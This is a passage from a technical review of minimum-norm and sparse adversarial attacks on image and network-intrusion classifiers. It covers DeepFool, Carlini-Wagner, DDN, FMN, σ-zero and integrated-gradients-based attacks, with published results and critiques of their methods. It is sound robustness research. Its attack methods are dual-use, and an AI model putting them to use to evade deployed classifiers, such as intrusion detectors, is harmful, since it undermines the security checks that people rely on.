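| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not reported |

DeepFool and L-BFGS found perturbations of similar size, but DeepFool was much faster. It took 1.1 seconds per image on the Network in Network model, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS.

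The comparison with FGSM is less fair. FGSM used one perturbation size for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so easy images received far larger perturbations than they needed. FGSM is also designed for L-infinity, but the table reports L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in L-infinity on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with three to five times in L2.

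### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition "the model is wrong" with a penalty. Their L2 attack minimises

size(δ)² + c·f(x + δ)

where c is a positive constant. In an untargeted attack, f is the positive part of the margin, which equals the margin while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks, for which f is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, again cut off at zero. Once the attack succeeds, f is flat, so only the size term still has an effect, and it pulls the input back towards the original. An optional setting, κ, moves the cut-off to −κ and produces examples that the model misclassifies with more confidence. The smallest perturbations come from κ = 0.

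The constant c determines whether the attack succeeds. On the two-input classifier, the best direction is straight down the gradient, so the attack only has to choose the distance t. For t below 0.2, it minimises t² + c·(1 − 5t), whose minimum is at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack fails because it stops at a distance of 0.1, where the margin is still 0.5. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at 0.2 and returns (−0.12, +0.16), the same answer as DeepFool.

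Any larger c gives the same minimum on this classifier. On a deep network, a large c makes the attack worse, because gradient descent at first reduces f without limiting the size of the perturbation. In Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore use a form of binary search to search for the smallest c that works. Using this c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

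The penalty has to use logits. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on MNIST, and the logit difference succeeded on every image. The same formula with probabilities succeeded on only 44% when the target was a random wrong class. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and hardly changes, so the attack needs an enormous c to start changing the image. One probability-based penalty needed an average c of about a million. The same c is far too large near the boundary, where the probability changes quickly.

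The third part of the attack keeps the input valid. Instead of adjusting δ directly, the attack adjusts an unrestricted variable w for each input value and sets

x + δ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so every choice of w gives a value between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore use Adam without clipping, which can disturb this optimiser because it carries information from one step to the next. The change of variables brought little benefit. With the logit penalty and random targets, clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations, and both methods always succeeded.

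The perturbations are so small that rounding to 8-bit pixel values can undo them. Carlini and Wagner round every image, repair any that no longer fool the network by changing one pixel value at a time, and only then count successes. Skipping the rounding can give a smaller perturbation, but one that an ordinary image file could not store.

### Carlini-Wagner in L0 and L-infinity

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change, then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed to the misclassification. The attack restores the pixel that contributed least and freezes it, then runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It stops when the L2 attack fails. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it left 1.5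 times as many changed pixels, evidently because the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how much it contributes to the misclassification.

An earlier L0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and using gradients to add the most useful pair at each step. On MNIST, with random targets, the better of two JSMA versions changed 45 pixels on average, compared with 16 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because each step would have required checking about 2³⁶ pairs of pixels.

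The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent reduces that change while the second largest grows and overtakes it, and then the reverse happens. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead penalises every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the attack gets all changes below it.

### Carlini and Wagner's published results

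All the perturbation sizes below are averages for inputs between 0 and 1, and the success rate was 100% in every case. L0 counts changed pixels, not changed input values.

| Dataset | Measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
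| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The easiest-target column is closest to an untargeted attack. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner picked the easiest and hardest targets from 100 random classes, so a search of all the classes could find easier and harder ones. The 48 pixels are 0.05% of a 299-by-299 image, while 8.5 pixels are 1.1% of an MNIST digit.

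The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 are lower than they would be on correctly classified images alone, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already misclassifies needs no perturbation. If about a fifth of the images count as zero, the average L2 size for the rest is about 0.21 rather than 0.17. The ImageNet figures include only images that the network classified correctly.

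Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones in every norm and on every dataset, but their results show the basic iterative method doing better in L-infinity for the easiest target on CIFAR-10. With a search over perturbation sizes, it reached a size of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for their attack, and ran about ten times faster.

### DDN

The search over c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. When Rony and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the best value of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value would suit all images. Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps a current size ε, initially 1, and repeats these steps:

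1. Take a step along the gradient of cross-entropy, scaled to a fixed length.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the previous point fooled the model, or increase it by 5% if not.
3. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to exactly size ε, then clip the input values to their range.

DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. On the two-input classifier, the perturbation's direction is right from the start, so DDN only has to adjust its size, which gets down to 0.203 after 33 steps and 0.2004 after 45. DeepFool needs one step there, but DDN can keep correcting its direction after it reaches the boundary, which helps when the boundary is curved.

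Rony and colleagues compared the three attacks on undefended networks, with inputs between 0 and 1. Each cell gives the mean L2 size of the perturbations from successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.97 (75.4%) | 0.180 (99.7%) | 0.380 (98.5%) | 25–98 |
| Carlini-Wagner, full search | 1.40 (100%) | 0.154 (100%) | 0.469 (100%) | 21,309–54,007 |
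| Carlini-Wagner, up to 100 steps | 1.59 (99.4%) | 0.173 (99.8%) | 0.986 (100%) | 48–100 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 (100%) | 0.150 (100%) | 0.383 (99.6%) | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 (100%) | 0.148 (100%) | 0.362 (100%) | 1,000 |

With 100 gradients, DDN came within 5% of the full Carlini-Wagner search on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took ten minutes with DDN and more than 35 hours with Carlini-Wagner.

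Carlini and Wagner's paper and one by Rony and colleagues report very different results for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured an average perturbation of 0.85 for DeepFool, five times the 0.17 for their own attack. Rony and colleagues trained the same architecture and found a gap of only 16%. On ImageNet, both teams attacked Inception v3 but ranked the two attacks in opposite order. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used the one in Foolbox, a public library of attacks. This probably explains much of the difference.

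The target network matters too. On a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Foolbox version of DeepFool found perturbations with an average L2 size of 0.51, while Carlini-Wagner's averaged 0.13. With perturbations limited to an L2 size of 0.5, the network appeared to keep 38.3% accuracy under DeepFool but only 0.2% under Carlini-Wagner. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, DeepFool averaged 4.96 and DDN 1.84. A low DeepFool score, such as the one in the later comparison with integrated gradients, may therefore be due to the code or the network as much as the method.

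DeepFool also had the smallest median on ImageNet, 0.266 against 0.319 for DDN with 1,000 steps. Rounding may explain the difference, because DDN's figures are for images rounded to 256 levels and DeepFool's may not be. A perturbation of size 0.266 spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input changes each value by about an eighth of a level, so saving unrounded images as ordinary image files could erase much of the perturbation.

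### The fast minimum-norm attack

DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) uses the margin as its loss and differs from DDN in how it sets and applies ε.

Until its first success, FMN sets ε with the same linear estimate as DeepFool. On the two-input classifier, the first estimate is exact in L2, L-infinity and L1. After the first success, FMN reduces ε by a small percentage whenever the current point fools the model and increases it otherwise. The percentage shrinks to 0.01% by the end of the run, so the search settles at the boundary.

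DDN rescales every perturbation to exactly size ε, which works badly in norms that favour sparse changes. FMN shrinks a perturbation only if it is larger than ε. Under L0, FMN keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the others.

Pintor and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with inputs between 0 and 1. Each run used about 1,000 forward passes and about 1,000 backward passes. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 size of the perturbation was 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner. In L1, the median was 3.04 for FMN and 3.75 for the next best attack, by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

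These figures are better than a single run would typically give, because each attack ran 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and only the best result counted. With the same settings for all images, the L2 medians were 0.67 for FMN, 0.66 for DDN and 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner. The L0 median rose from 8 changed values to 11 for FMN, and from 8 to 28 for the Brendel-Bethge attack. FMN's main advantages are therefore its results in L0 and L1 and how little tuning it needs, while in L2 it is about as good as DDN.

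FMN also matched or beat PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks. Against a ResNet-18 at an L2 perturbation size of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. The L-infinity comparison used a size of 0.0004, a tenth of one 8-bit level, so it is more a test of the optimisers than of attacks on stored images.

A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), adds a search for good settings. It also starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely.

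### Adjusting the penalty during the attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack finishes a full optimisation run before it tries another value of c. An older method from constrained optimisation treats the weight on the constraint as a second unknown, called a multiplier, and updates it during the search. The multiplier increases while the model still classifies the input correctly and decreases once the model misclassifies it.

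On the two-input classifier, the multiplier plays the role of c. Suppose it starts at 0.04 and, after each minimisation, increases by 0.04 times the remaining margin. The first margin is 0.5, which raises the multiplier to 0.06, and the next is 0.25, which raises it to 0.07. The multiplier continues towards 0.08, the value found above, so a single search finds both c and the perturbation.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook version of this approach was too slow to compete. Its attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multiplier together at every step and smooths the multiplier with a moving average. Because the distance is one term in the sum, ALMA can minimise it even when it has no simple projection. ALMA works with L1, L2, CIEDE2000 (a measure of colour difference), and SSIM and LPIPS (two measures of how similar images look).

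*PDPGD* (2021) treats the problem as a game in which one player changes the perturbation to minimise the combined objective and the other changes the penalty weight to maximise it. For L0, L1 and L-infinity, whose gradients are missing or unhelpful, the attack handles the size term with a separate proximal operation after each gradient step. For L1, this operation moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets changes no larger than that amount to zero.

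### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, designed an attack specifically for L0. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation, the sum over all input values of

δi² / (δi² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A value that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, one that changes by 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged one adds nothing. The attack minimises the total of two terms, the positive part of the margin and this sum divided by the number of input values. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, the first term becomes zero once the model misclassifies the input, and the search then focuses on making the perturbation sparser, but here there is no constant c to tune.

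The approximation on its own leaves many tiny changes that still count towards L0, so after each step σ-zero undoes every change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the current point fools the model, and falls when it does not.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues tested σ-zero on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries, per image. They count changed input values, not pixels. The first two columns of figures give σ-zero's success rate when it may change at most 24 or 50 values. The other three give the median number of changed values for σ-zero, FMN and the Brendel-Bethge attack.

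| Network | 24 values | 50 values | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 83.8% | 99.98% | 16 | 29 | 19 |
| MNIST, trained with TRADES | 98.0% | 100% | 9 | 24 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 76.5% | 95.4% | 11 | 26 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 38.6% | 73.0% | 32 | 52 | 34 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 95.9% | 5 | 12 | 7 |
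| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity | 50.7% | 65.1% | 23 | 58 | 31 |

Images that the network already misclassifies count as successes with a perturbation of zero, which lowers the medians, especially on ImageNet. PDPGD did worse than FMN in L0, with a median of 63 on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks.

The Brendel-Bethge attack came closest to matching σ-zero on most networks but was far slower. On the ImageNet ResNet-18 it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero and 0.7 for FMN.

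Tuning may account for part of σ-zero's lead over FMN, because the rival attacks ran with their default settings. Pintor and colleagues had earlier tested FMN on what appears to be the same L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network. They got a median of 17 after tuning FMN for the dataset and 11 after tuning it for each image. The second figure matches σ-zero's result, but FMN needed many runs per image and σ-zero needed one. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was not among the rivals, and its pixel counts come from targeted attacks on other networks, so comparing them with σ-zero's results does not show which attack is stronger.

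Cinà, Villani and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that take a fixed L0 budget. With up to 100 values changed, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images against the defended ImageNet network in the table, while the best fixed-budget attack succeeded on 66.3%. The results were closer on the smaller datasets. On a second CIFAR-10 network, trained against L1 attacks, a version of PGD for sparse changes beat σ-zero at all three budgets, by at most 1.9 percentage points. On the TRADES-trained MNIST network with a budget of 24, a random search that uses no gradients succeeded on 98.9% of images and σ-zero on 98.1%.

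## Using integrated gradients to choose which input values to change

A sparse attack requires choosing which input values to change as well as how far to change them. One approach is to rank the values and change only those at the top. JSMA ranks them by gradient. Two attacks from 2021, IFPA and IUA, rank them by integrated gradients, a method developed to explain predictions.

### JSMA

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced JSMA as a targeted attack. To reach a chosen class t, it computes two slopes for each input value i:

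- a, the rate at which the score of class t changes as value i increases
- b, the rate at which the sum of all the other scores changes

Increasing an input value helps the attack if a is positive and b is negative. JSMA scores such a value at a·|b| and every other value at zero. A second version of the score, with the signs reversed, identifies values to decrease.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA searches for pairs and adds their slopes. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, which fails the second condition, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, which fails the first. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both. Slopes like these can come from logits but not from probabilities, which sum to one, so b would always equal −a and add no information.

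On MNIST, JSMA sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the network predicts class t. Papernot and colleagues report that it succeeds 97.10% of the time and changes an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Computing both slopes takes one forward and two backward passes, so changing 16 pairs takes about 48 queries.

### What integrated gradients measure

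Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted to measure how much each input value contributes to a prediction. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), compares the input x with a reference input r that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. If F is the model's score for a class, the IG score of value i is

IGi = (xi − ri) × ∫ ∂F/∂xi da, with the slope taken at r + a·(x − r) and a running from 0 to 1

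The integral is the average slope along the straight line from the reference to the input. In practice, a sum over S evenly spaced points replaces it:

IGi ≈ (xi − ri) × (1/S) × [sum over k = 1 to S of ∂F/∂xi at r + (k/S)·(x − r)]

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. At two queries per point, computing the scores for one input takes 40 to 600 queries.

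The scores of all the values add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called completeness. It holds because the rate at which F changes along the line is the sum of each value's slope times the distance that value moves, and integrating this rate gives the total change in F. If the approximate scores do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(r), S is too small.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to deal with saturation, where a score stops changing with an input value that helped to produce it. Their example is a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which suggests that x does not matter, even though the function rose from 0 to 1 as x went from 0 to 2. The average gradient over that range is ½, so the IG score is 2 × ½ = 1. The sum used to approximate this score gives 0.8 with five points and 0.96 with 25.

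If an attacker may change x by at most 0.5, the zero gradient correctly indicates that no permitted change affects the function. The IG score becomes useful only when the attacker can change x by more than 1.

### The choice of reference and path

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has a class score near zero. The choice of reference can change how the input values rank. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), each value scores ½. With a reference of (1, 0), the first value scores 0 and the second scores 1.

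Any smooth path from the reference to the input gives the same total, but different paths may divide it differently among the input values. If the path from (0, 0) first raises x1 to 1 and then raises x2, the whole total goes to x2, because changing x1 has no effect while x2 is zero.

A black reference is only one option, and it is easy to get wrong in code. If the code subtracts the mean from the pixel values, an array of zeros represents a uniform image of average brightness rather than a black one.

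Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the noise that accumulates along the straight path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that this path brings in fine texture and large shapes at the same rate, and that networks react erratically to fine texture. Their path uses a matrix decomposition to bring in the large shapes first. They tested rankings by adding pixels to an image in order of score, then removing them in the same order, and taking the difference between the model's average confidence in the two runs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, their method scored 0.342, standard IG scored 0.159, and gradient times input, which is IG with a black reference and a single point, scored 0.104. Their method took 16% longer than standard IG. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still limited by its dependence on a fixed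 reference.

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average the scores over references spread evenly along the path. They prove that this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each position a by a, where a rises from 0 at the original reference to 1 at the input, so gradients near the original reference count for less. If the gradient noise is independent from point to point, the variance of each score falls to a third, but the scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(r).

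The lower variance does not necessarily give a better ranking. On a linear model, the scores fall by half but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the scores. The method can improve the ranking only if the gradients nearer the input carry more of the useful information.

### IFPA

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *IWA*, propose two untargeted white-box attacks that use IG to choose which values to change. The first, the integrated gradient-based finite point attack (IFPA), changes a number of values that the user sets in advance. It works as follows:

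1. Start with the original input.
2. Compute the IG score of every input value for the true class's logit.
3. Select the N values with the highest scores and build a mask with 1 for these and 0 for the rest.
4. Compute the objective, which is the true class's logit plus c times the L1 or L2 size of the perturbation.
5. Use the Adam optimiser to compute a step that lowers the objective, multiply the step by the mask and apply it.
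6. Clip the input values to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for a fixed number of iterations and return the result.

The mask limits the L0 size to N, and the penalty is meant to keep the changes to the selected values small. IFPA uses IG only for the selection in steps 2 and 3, then follows the ordinary gradient.

The published pseudocode for IFPA applies each step to the original input instead of the current one. This is probably a misprint, because the perturbation would then never grow larger than one step. A reimplementation should update the current input.

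The objective resembles Carlini and Wagner's but lacks two of its features. First, it leaves out the other classes' logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the true class, a change that lowers the first by 1 and the second by 2 improves the objective but raises the margin from 2 to 3. Second, it continues to reward lowering the true class's logit after the model is wrong. Suppose the other logit of the two-input classifier is fixed at zero, so that the true class's logit equals the margin. If IFPA may change only x1, lowering it by t gives an objective of 1 − 3t + ct. With c below 3 and enough iterations, IFPA lowers x1 by 0.6, to 0, although lowering it by just over 1/3 is enough to change the prediction. With c above 3, the objective is best when x1 is unchanged, so no value of c makes IFPA stop at the boundary.

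### The L1 penalty

Wang and colleagues base their L1 penalty on the same proximal step that PDPGD uses, which replaces each change v with

sign(v) · max(|v| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.1, changes of 0.25, −0.04 and 0.10 become 0.15, 0 and 0. For each change v, the result is the number u that minimises ½(u − v)² + λ|u|, which balances staying close to v against having a small absolute value.

PDPGD applies this formula to the perturbation itself. Wang and colleagues instead substitute it for the L1 term in the objective, and their pseudocode has no separate proximal step. Taken literally, their objective does not penalise changes smaller than λ, and it penalises larger changes only by the amount they exceed λ. It therefore does not push small changes to zero, so only the mask makes the perturbation sparse.

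### IUA

The user of IFPA has to guess N. If N is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack changes more values than it needs to. The second attack, the integrated-based universal attack (IUA), does not require the user to choose N. It ranks all the values by IG score, starts with only the first allowed to change, and adds the others one at a time in order. It stops as soon as the model's prediction is wrong, so it does not overshoot the decision boundary as IFPA can.

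The text and the pseudocode differ on when IUA adds a value. According to the text, it adds one per epoch, which suggests a full round of optimisation for each new value. In the pseudocode, the counter is inside the inner loop, so IUA adds a value after every step.

The number of steps IUA runs before adding a value affects the L0 size. Suppose each step on the two-input classifier moves every free value by 0.05, and x1 ranks first. If IUA runs up to ten steps before adding a value, it succeeds on the seventh step and changes only x1. Adding a value after every step makes it succeed on the fourth step, but it then changes both values.

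IUA also ranks the values only once, at the original input, whereas JSMA ranks them again after every change. If changing the first few values makes another one much more useful, JSMA can change that value next, but IUA still follows its original order.

### Contribution and sensitivity

Wang and colleagues justify their ranking with an intuition. If the attacker changes the value that contributes most, they write, "the prediction result must change". The two-input classifier shows that this does not follow. With a reference of (0, 0), its values at x = (0.6, 0.4) are:

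| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the margin | 3 | −4 |
| IG score | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Change needed if only this value moves | −1/3 | +1/4 |

The scores add up to 0.2, which is the margin at x minus the margin at the reference (1.0 − 0.8). IFPA with N = 1 picks x1, which has to move by 1/3. Ranking by gradient size picks x2, which has to move by only 1/4.

The two rankings differ because the IG score measures how much a value has contributed to the margin compared with the reference, while the gradient measures how much a small further change to that value would affect the margin. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. An investor puts $100,000 into one that returns 1.05 times the money and $1,000 into another that returns 10 times the money. The first contributes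 $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000, but an extra dollar would earn far more in the second.

Ancona and colleagues name adversarial perturbations as a use for gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) also distinguishes this sensitivity from how much each value contributed to the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the converse point that plain gradients are unsuitable for explaining contribution.

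IFPA can also rank input values poorly because of the sign of their scores. The score of −1.6 means that x2 is already lowering the margin, and raising x2 further would lower the margin more. But IFPA puts x2 last because it ranks values from the highest score to the lowest.

An input value equal to its reference always has an IG score of zero, however steep its gradient. At (0.6, 0), the two-input classifier has a margin of 2.6 and IG scores of 1.8 for x1 and 0 for x2. Lowering x1 to 0 still leaves a margin of 0.8, so IFPA with N = 1 cannot succeed, even though raising x2 by 0.65 would reach the boundary.

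This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black. With a black reference, every black pixel scores zero and ranks behind all the pixels that support the true class. IFPA therefore starts by changing the digit's strokes, while JSMA succeeds by brightening pixels. The same problem affects tables in which each category has its own column, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. With a reference of zeros, every column set to 0 scores zero.

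Wang and colleagues also make a visual argument, comparing two maps of a handwritten 4. They find the IG map more precise than the gradient map, with more detail at the edges. However, an IG score includes the difference between the pixel and its reference, so with a black reference the digit's own shape appears in the map. Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the sharpness of such maps comes from the image itself.

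### When integrated gradients could rank better

IG has an advantage over the gradient when a value is saturated and the attacker may change it by a large amount, as is usual under an L0 limit. Consider a classifier with the margin

m(x) = 5·min(x1, 0.8) + x2 − 3.5

At (0.9, 0.5), the margin is 1.0 and its gradient is (0, 1), so ranking by gradient selects x2. Lowering x2 to 0 only halves the margin. With a reference of (0, 0), the IG scores are 4 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so ranking by IG selects x1. Lowering x1 to 0.6 brings the input to the decision boundary.

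IFPA would still fail on this classifier. It would choose x1 correctly, but the gradient there is zero, so Adam would have no direction to move it. To benefit from the better ranking, an attack would need to try large changes, as JSMA does when it sets pixels to an extreme value.

IG may also be better when many values change together. On an MNIST network, Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero in order of attribution score and measured how far the true class's score fell. They compared IG's ranking with one based on removing each pixel by itself. The single-pixel ranking did better at first, but IG overtook it after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that removing one white pixel may matter little while its neighbours remain, even though removing the whole group has a large effect. The experiment did not include a plain gradient ranking, and it only moved pixels towards the reference.

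A different reference could make IG more suitable for attacks. For a linear model with no limit on the size of each change, the best value to change is the one with the largest product of slope and the distance it can move in the harmful direction. In the two-input classifier, x1 can fall by 0.6, which lowers the margin by 1.8, and x2 can rise by 0.6, which lowers it by 2.4. Setting the reference to (0, 1), the permitted input with the lowest margin, gives IG scores of exactly 1.8 and 2.4 and ranks x2 first. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack similarly multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient, which measures the pixel's contribution relative to an adversarial example instead of a black image.

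Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS attack*, provide some evidence that an IG ranking works on larger images. Their attack also chooses values by IG score, then optimises them with a method that estimates the curvature of the loss. To test the ranking, they ran several attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, on the highest-scoring values, on random values and on the lowest-scoring values. The success rates for Carlini-Wagner against a ResNet-34 on ImageNet were:

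| Values the attack may change | Highest IG scores | Random | Lowest IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.3% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 400 | 85.1% | 60.7% | 37.8% |
| 1,000 | 96.2% | 93.2% | 68.3% |

Ranking input values by integrated gradients helps most when the attack can change only a few of them. When it can change 1,000 of the image's 196,608 values, choosing them at random succeeds almost as often as choosing the highest-scoring ones, but the average L2 size of the perturbation is 3.64 instead of 1.86.

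Zhang and colleagues did not test ranking input values by the plain gradient, which needs only two queries, while IG needs at least 40 at the usual settings. Their results show that IG picks better values to change than random selection does, but they don't show that averaging gradients along a path works better than using the gradient at the input.

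## The published comparison of integrated gradients with five earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues compared IUA with FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on two image datasets and one tabular dataset of network connections. IUA changed far fewer input values than any of the five, and it ranked first or second in success rate on two of the three datasets. However, none of the five is designed to change few values, and judging by the published numbers, some of them seem to have run badly.

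### The models and the results

The researchers trained one undefended network for each dataset:

- NSL-KDD, with 122 input values per row and five classes. The network had four hidden layers and was 78.96% accurate on the test set.
- MNIST. The network had four convolutional layers and was 95.38% accurate.
- CIFAR-10. The network was a ResNet-18 and was 95.36% accurate.

The MNIST network had an error rate of 4.6%, which is high for that dataset. The two MNIST networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked in 2015 had error rates of 1% and 1.7%.

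In the results below, IUA-L1 and IUA-L2 are the versions of IUA with an L1 or L2 penalty in the objective. The last three columns show mean perturbation sizes, and L0 counts each colour channel separately.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | IUA-L1 | 93.43% | 4.63 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| | IUA-L2 | 93.38% | 4.84 | 1.24 | 0.49 |
| | FGSM | 86.67% | 60.75 | 5.89 | 0.76 |
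| | Basic iterative | 89.55% | 75.16 | 5.24 | 0.66 |
| | PGD | 98.62% | 120.02 | 19.29 | 3.02 |
| | DeepFool | 44.00% | 58.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 90.10% | 121.78 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | IUA-L1 | 96.68% | 333 | 679 | 31.31 |
| | IUA-L2 | 99.27% | 83 | 130 | 14.60 |
| | FGSM | 63.02% | 746 | 597 | 21.85 |
| | Basic iterative | 91.00% | 783 | 510 | 21.81 |
| | PGD | 93.90% | 784 | 546 | 27.95 |
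| | DeepFool | 54.00% | 784 | 434 | 19.07 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 99.22% | 774 | 446 | 19.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | IUA-L1 | 78.00% | 348 | 1,042 | 41.94 |
| | IUA-L2 | 83.24% | 283 | 236 | 26.76 |
| | FGSM | 58.25% | 3,072 | 2,215 | 50.74 |
| | Basic iterative | 84.08% | 2,991 | 1,604 | 35.97 |
| | PGD | 89.87% | 3,072 | 3,186 | 66.97 |
| | DeepFool | 52.63% | 3,072 | 2,189 | 51.20 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 91.59% | 3,055 | 2,122 | 50.19 |

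On MNIST, IUA-L2 and Carlini-Wagner succeeded almost equally often, but IUA-L2 changed 83 values while Carlini-Wagner changed 774. On CIFAR-10, IUA-L2 changed less than a tenth as many values as Carlini-Wagner, but its success rate was 8 percentage points lower.

The researchers tested IFPA separately, on 10,000 NSL-KDD rows and 1,000 images from each of the other datasets. Its success rate passed 90% when it changed about 10 values on NSL-KDD, 55 on MNIST and 190 on CIFAR-10, or 6–8% of the input values in each case. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are for the version with the L2 penalty.

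IUA is meant to find the right number of values to change for each input, but these counts suggest that it changes more than necessary. On MNIST it changed 83 values on average, with a standard deviation of 39, although 55 were enough for IFPA on nine images in ten. On CIFAR-10 it changed more values than IFPA and succeeded less often. The published pseudocode frees another value after every optimisation step, which could explain the extra changes.

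### Few changed values or small changes

All five earlier attacks are dense, meaning that they spread the perturbation over many values. This includes Carlini-Wagner, because the researchers evidently ran its L2 version, not its L0 version. Comparing the five attacks' L0 sizes with IUA's mostly confirms that they are dense.

NSL-KDD shows the trade-off clearly. Carlini-Wagner changed nearly all 122 columns, but by an average of only 0.005 each. IUA-L1 changed fewer than five columns, by an average of 0.27. Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were therefore half the size of IUA's in L1 and a third of the size in L2, with a success rate 3 points lower. Which attack did better depends on whether the attacker finds it harder to change many columns or to change a few by a lot. (Whether the altered rows describe possible network connections is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

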